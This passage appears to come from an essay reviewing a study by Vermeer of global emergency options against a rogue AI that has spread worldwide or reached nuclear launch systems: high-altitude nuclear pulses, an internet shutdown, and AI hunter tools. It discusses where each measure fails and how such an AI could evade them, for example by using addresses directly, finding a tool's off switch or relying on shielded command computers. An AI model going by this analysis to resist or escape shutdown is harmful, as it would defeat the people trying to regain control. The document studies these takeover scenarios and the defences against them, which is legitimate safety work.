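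He considers three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect: nuclear pulses, an internet shutdown, and AI tools sent against the rogue AI. He leaves out network isolation and power cuts as too local. He also leaves out high-powered microwave weapons and missile strikes on power stations and data centres, because they would be hard to use on a global scale. The paper is a preliminary study and does not discuss an AI that already has access to nuclear weapons, which would make all three options harder.

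### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear explosion in space sends a strong electromagnetic pulse to the ground below. Vermeer's first option uses the fastest part of this pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. A slower part could wreck power grids.

The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, and above a certain size a bigger bomb barely raises that peak. A wire 1 cm long would pick up about 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the same wire indoors would pick up about 50 volts. Data centres may well be built like this. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without setting off a bomb.

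The explosion has to be lower than about 100 km to produce the strongest fields on the ground. It then affects more than a million square kilometres, but exceeds 75% of full strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that level would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. To cover a tenth of the world's land, which he offers as an extreme example, the number would be:

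10% × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

The atmosphere would need an unknown amount of time to recover between detonations. An AI with launch access could fire its missiles during the first recovery period.

Vermeer lists four assumptions that would all have to hold: the pulses damage enough equipment, enough suitable weapons are available, the AI is harmed more than humanity is, and other nuclear powers do not retaliate. He thinks it is extremely unlikely that all four would hold.

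The third assumption looks especially weak if the AI is inside a nuclear command system. Since the 1990s, the US military has had a standard for shielding command sites on the ground against these pulses. The computers from which an AI might launch missiles are therefore more likely to survive than ordinary telephone exchanges and power lines. Brookings (2022) lists nuclear pulses among the threats to the armed forces' own communications, along with jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites and undersea cables. A pulse meant to cut off the AI might disable the links people needed to warn launch crews and leave the AI running.

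On the fourth assumption, Vermeer writes that pulses over other countries would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" unless the United States had explained itself convincingly first. Pulses over American territory alone would be less provocative, but other countries' satellites would still detect the missile launches.

Another problem, which Vermeer had no reason to consider, is that the order to launch the missiles carrying these warheads goes through NC3. A government that had lost control of NC3 to an AI could not count on it to deliver dozens of warheads to the right points in space. If the government still reliably controlled that many missiles, it would probably do better to safe them.

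Vermeer accepts that there might be enough weapons for a smaller set of targets, such as all the data centres in one country. But he thinks that if people know where the targets are, less destructive measures, such as cutting their power, would probably be better.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and to keep its copies from working together. It would not destroy existing copies, so people would still have to find and remove each one, and organise that work without the internet.

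Vermeer looks at three ways to do it. The first targets routing, the system by which networks tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If all the large companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control almost all of these companies simultaneously, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the change. If the government controlled only the American companies, it might still cut US networks off from the rest of the world, including from copies of the AI in other countries.

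Name servers are an easier target. They translate names such as website addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other servers keep copies of the root servers' information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after the root servers were shut down. An AI could also use the numbers directly. Vermeer calls the name system a solution to a human problem, and losing it would probably hinder people more than the AI.

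The last method is to physically disconnect the internet. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites around the world, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, so it would be impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to help. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would remain. A more thorough shutdown would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

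Vermeer expects physical disconnection to slow traffic without stopping it. How much this helps depends on what the AI is trying to send. An AI with one terabyte of weights could copy itself in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would need three months at one megabit a second. A launch order of 150 characters would cross the slower connection in about a thousandth of a second. Slowing the internet could therefore greatly help to contain an AI that was still spreading, but do almost nothing to stop one that was ready to launch.

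Shutting down the internet would do even less if the AI was inside an isolated military network, because launch orders do not have to travel over the internet. The people trying to stop the AI might depend on the internet much more, since they would need to reach data centre operators, AI companies and foreign governments. Vermeer also includes some military functions among the activities that rely on it. Other countries would probably not mistake a shutdown by itself for a nuclear attack. But during a crisis, a government that had lost contact with its embassies and its rivals might suspect a cyberattack intended to prepare for one.

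### Sending AI tools after the AI

The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes two kinds of narrow tools for this, with little or no autonomy. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A hunter/killer AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

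Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. Digital vermin would also need to modify themselves fast enough to keep up with an opponent trying to remove them. Designers could give them an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

A hunter/killer with strict limits might lose to a rogue AI that has none, but one with as much independence as its target might go rogue too. Vermeer thinks greater computing power could make up for the limits, because the government could give its tool whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could. He thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, although they are highly speculative.

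They are also the only option of the three that might match the AI's speed. But if the AI were in an isolated command network, people would have to carry the tool in by hand or send it through whatever gap the rogue AI had used. The network would then contain two programs skilled at breaking into computers, one under uncertain control. Digital vermin would be a particularly bad choice there because they use up processing power, which could slow the machines that crews rely on to monitor their missiles and cancel a false launch command.

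A tool that copied itself could also cross borders. If it turned up in Russian or Chinese command computers, it would pose the same danger as a left-of-launch cyberattack. A government could confine the tool to its own networks, but then it would not reach copies of the AI abroad.

### Combining the options

The table applies each measure to an AI that is inside an isolated command network and can launch missiles. Apart from Vermeer's warning about nuclear pulses, its answers are inferences from how the measures work.

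| Measure | Would it reach the AI? | Would it block people's own stop orders? | Could other states take it for a first strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting the model at its developer | No | No | No |
| Disconnecting the command network from outside | No, though it would cut off copies elsewhere | Not if the lines to the missiles stay connected | Unlikely |
| Cutting power to the AI's computers | Yes, if staff also stop the backup power | Yes, if the same machines carry the orders | Unlikely |
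| Nuclear pulses | Doubtful, because of shielding | Probably | Yes |
| Internet shutdown | No | Some, especially those to companies and other governments | Possibly, in a crisis |
| AI tools | Only if people get them into the network | Possibly, by slowing the computers | Yes, if they entered foreign command systems |

Vermeer suggests that the three global options might work better in sequence. A government could first send AI tools against the rogue AI, then shut down the internet to keep any surviving copies of it from spreading, and use nuclear pulses only if everything else had failed. The tools have to go first because they need the internet to spread. This sequence is reasonable against an AI that is still gathering strength, but it has the same flaw as disarming in stages if the AI can already launch missiles.

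Overall, he concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, even if the threat is clear and leaders accept enormous damage. He puts more hope in preventing such an emergency, and in planning with other countries beforehand so that each could act quickly on its own territory. If an AI might gain launch access, those plans would have to specify who may unplug a command network without waiting for permission, and how those people would recognise a genuine instruction to plug it back in.
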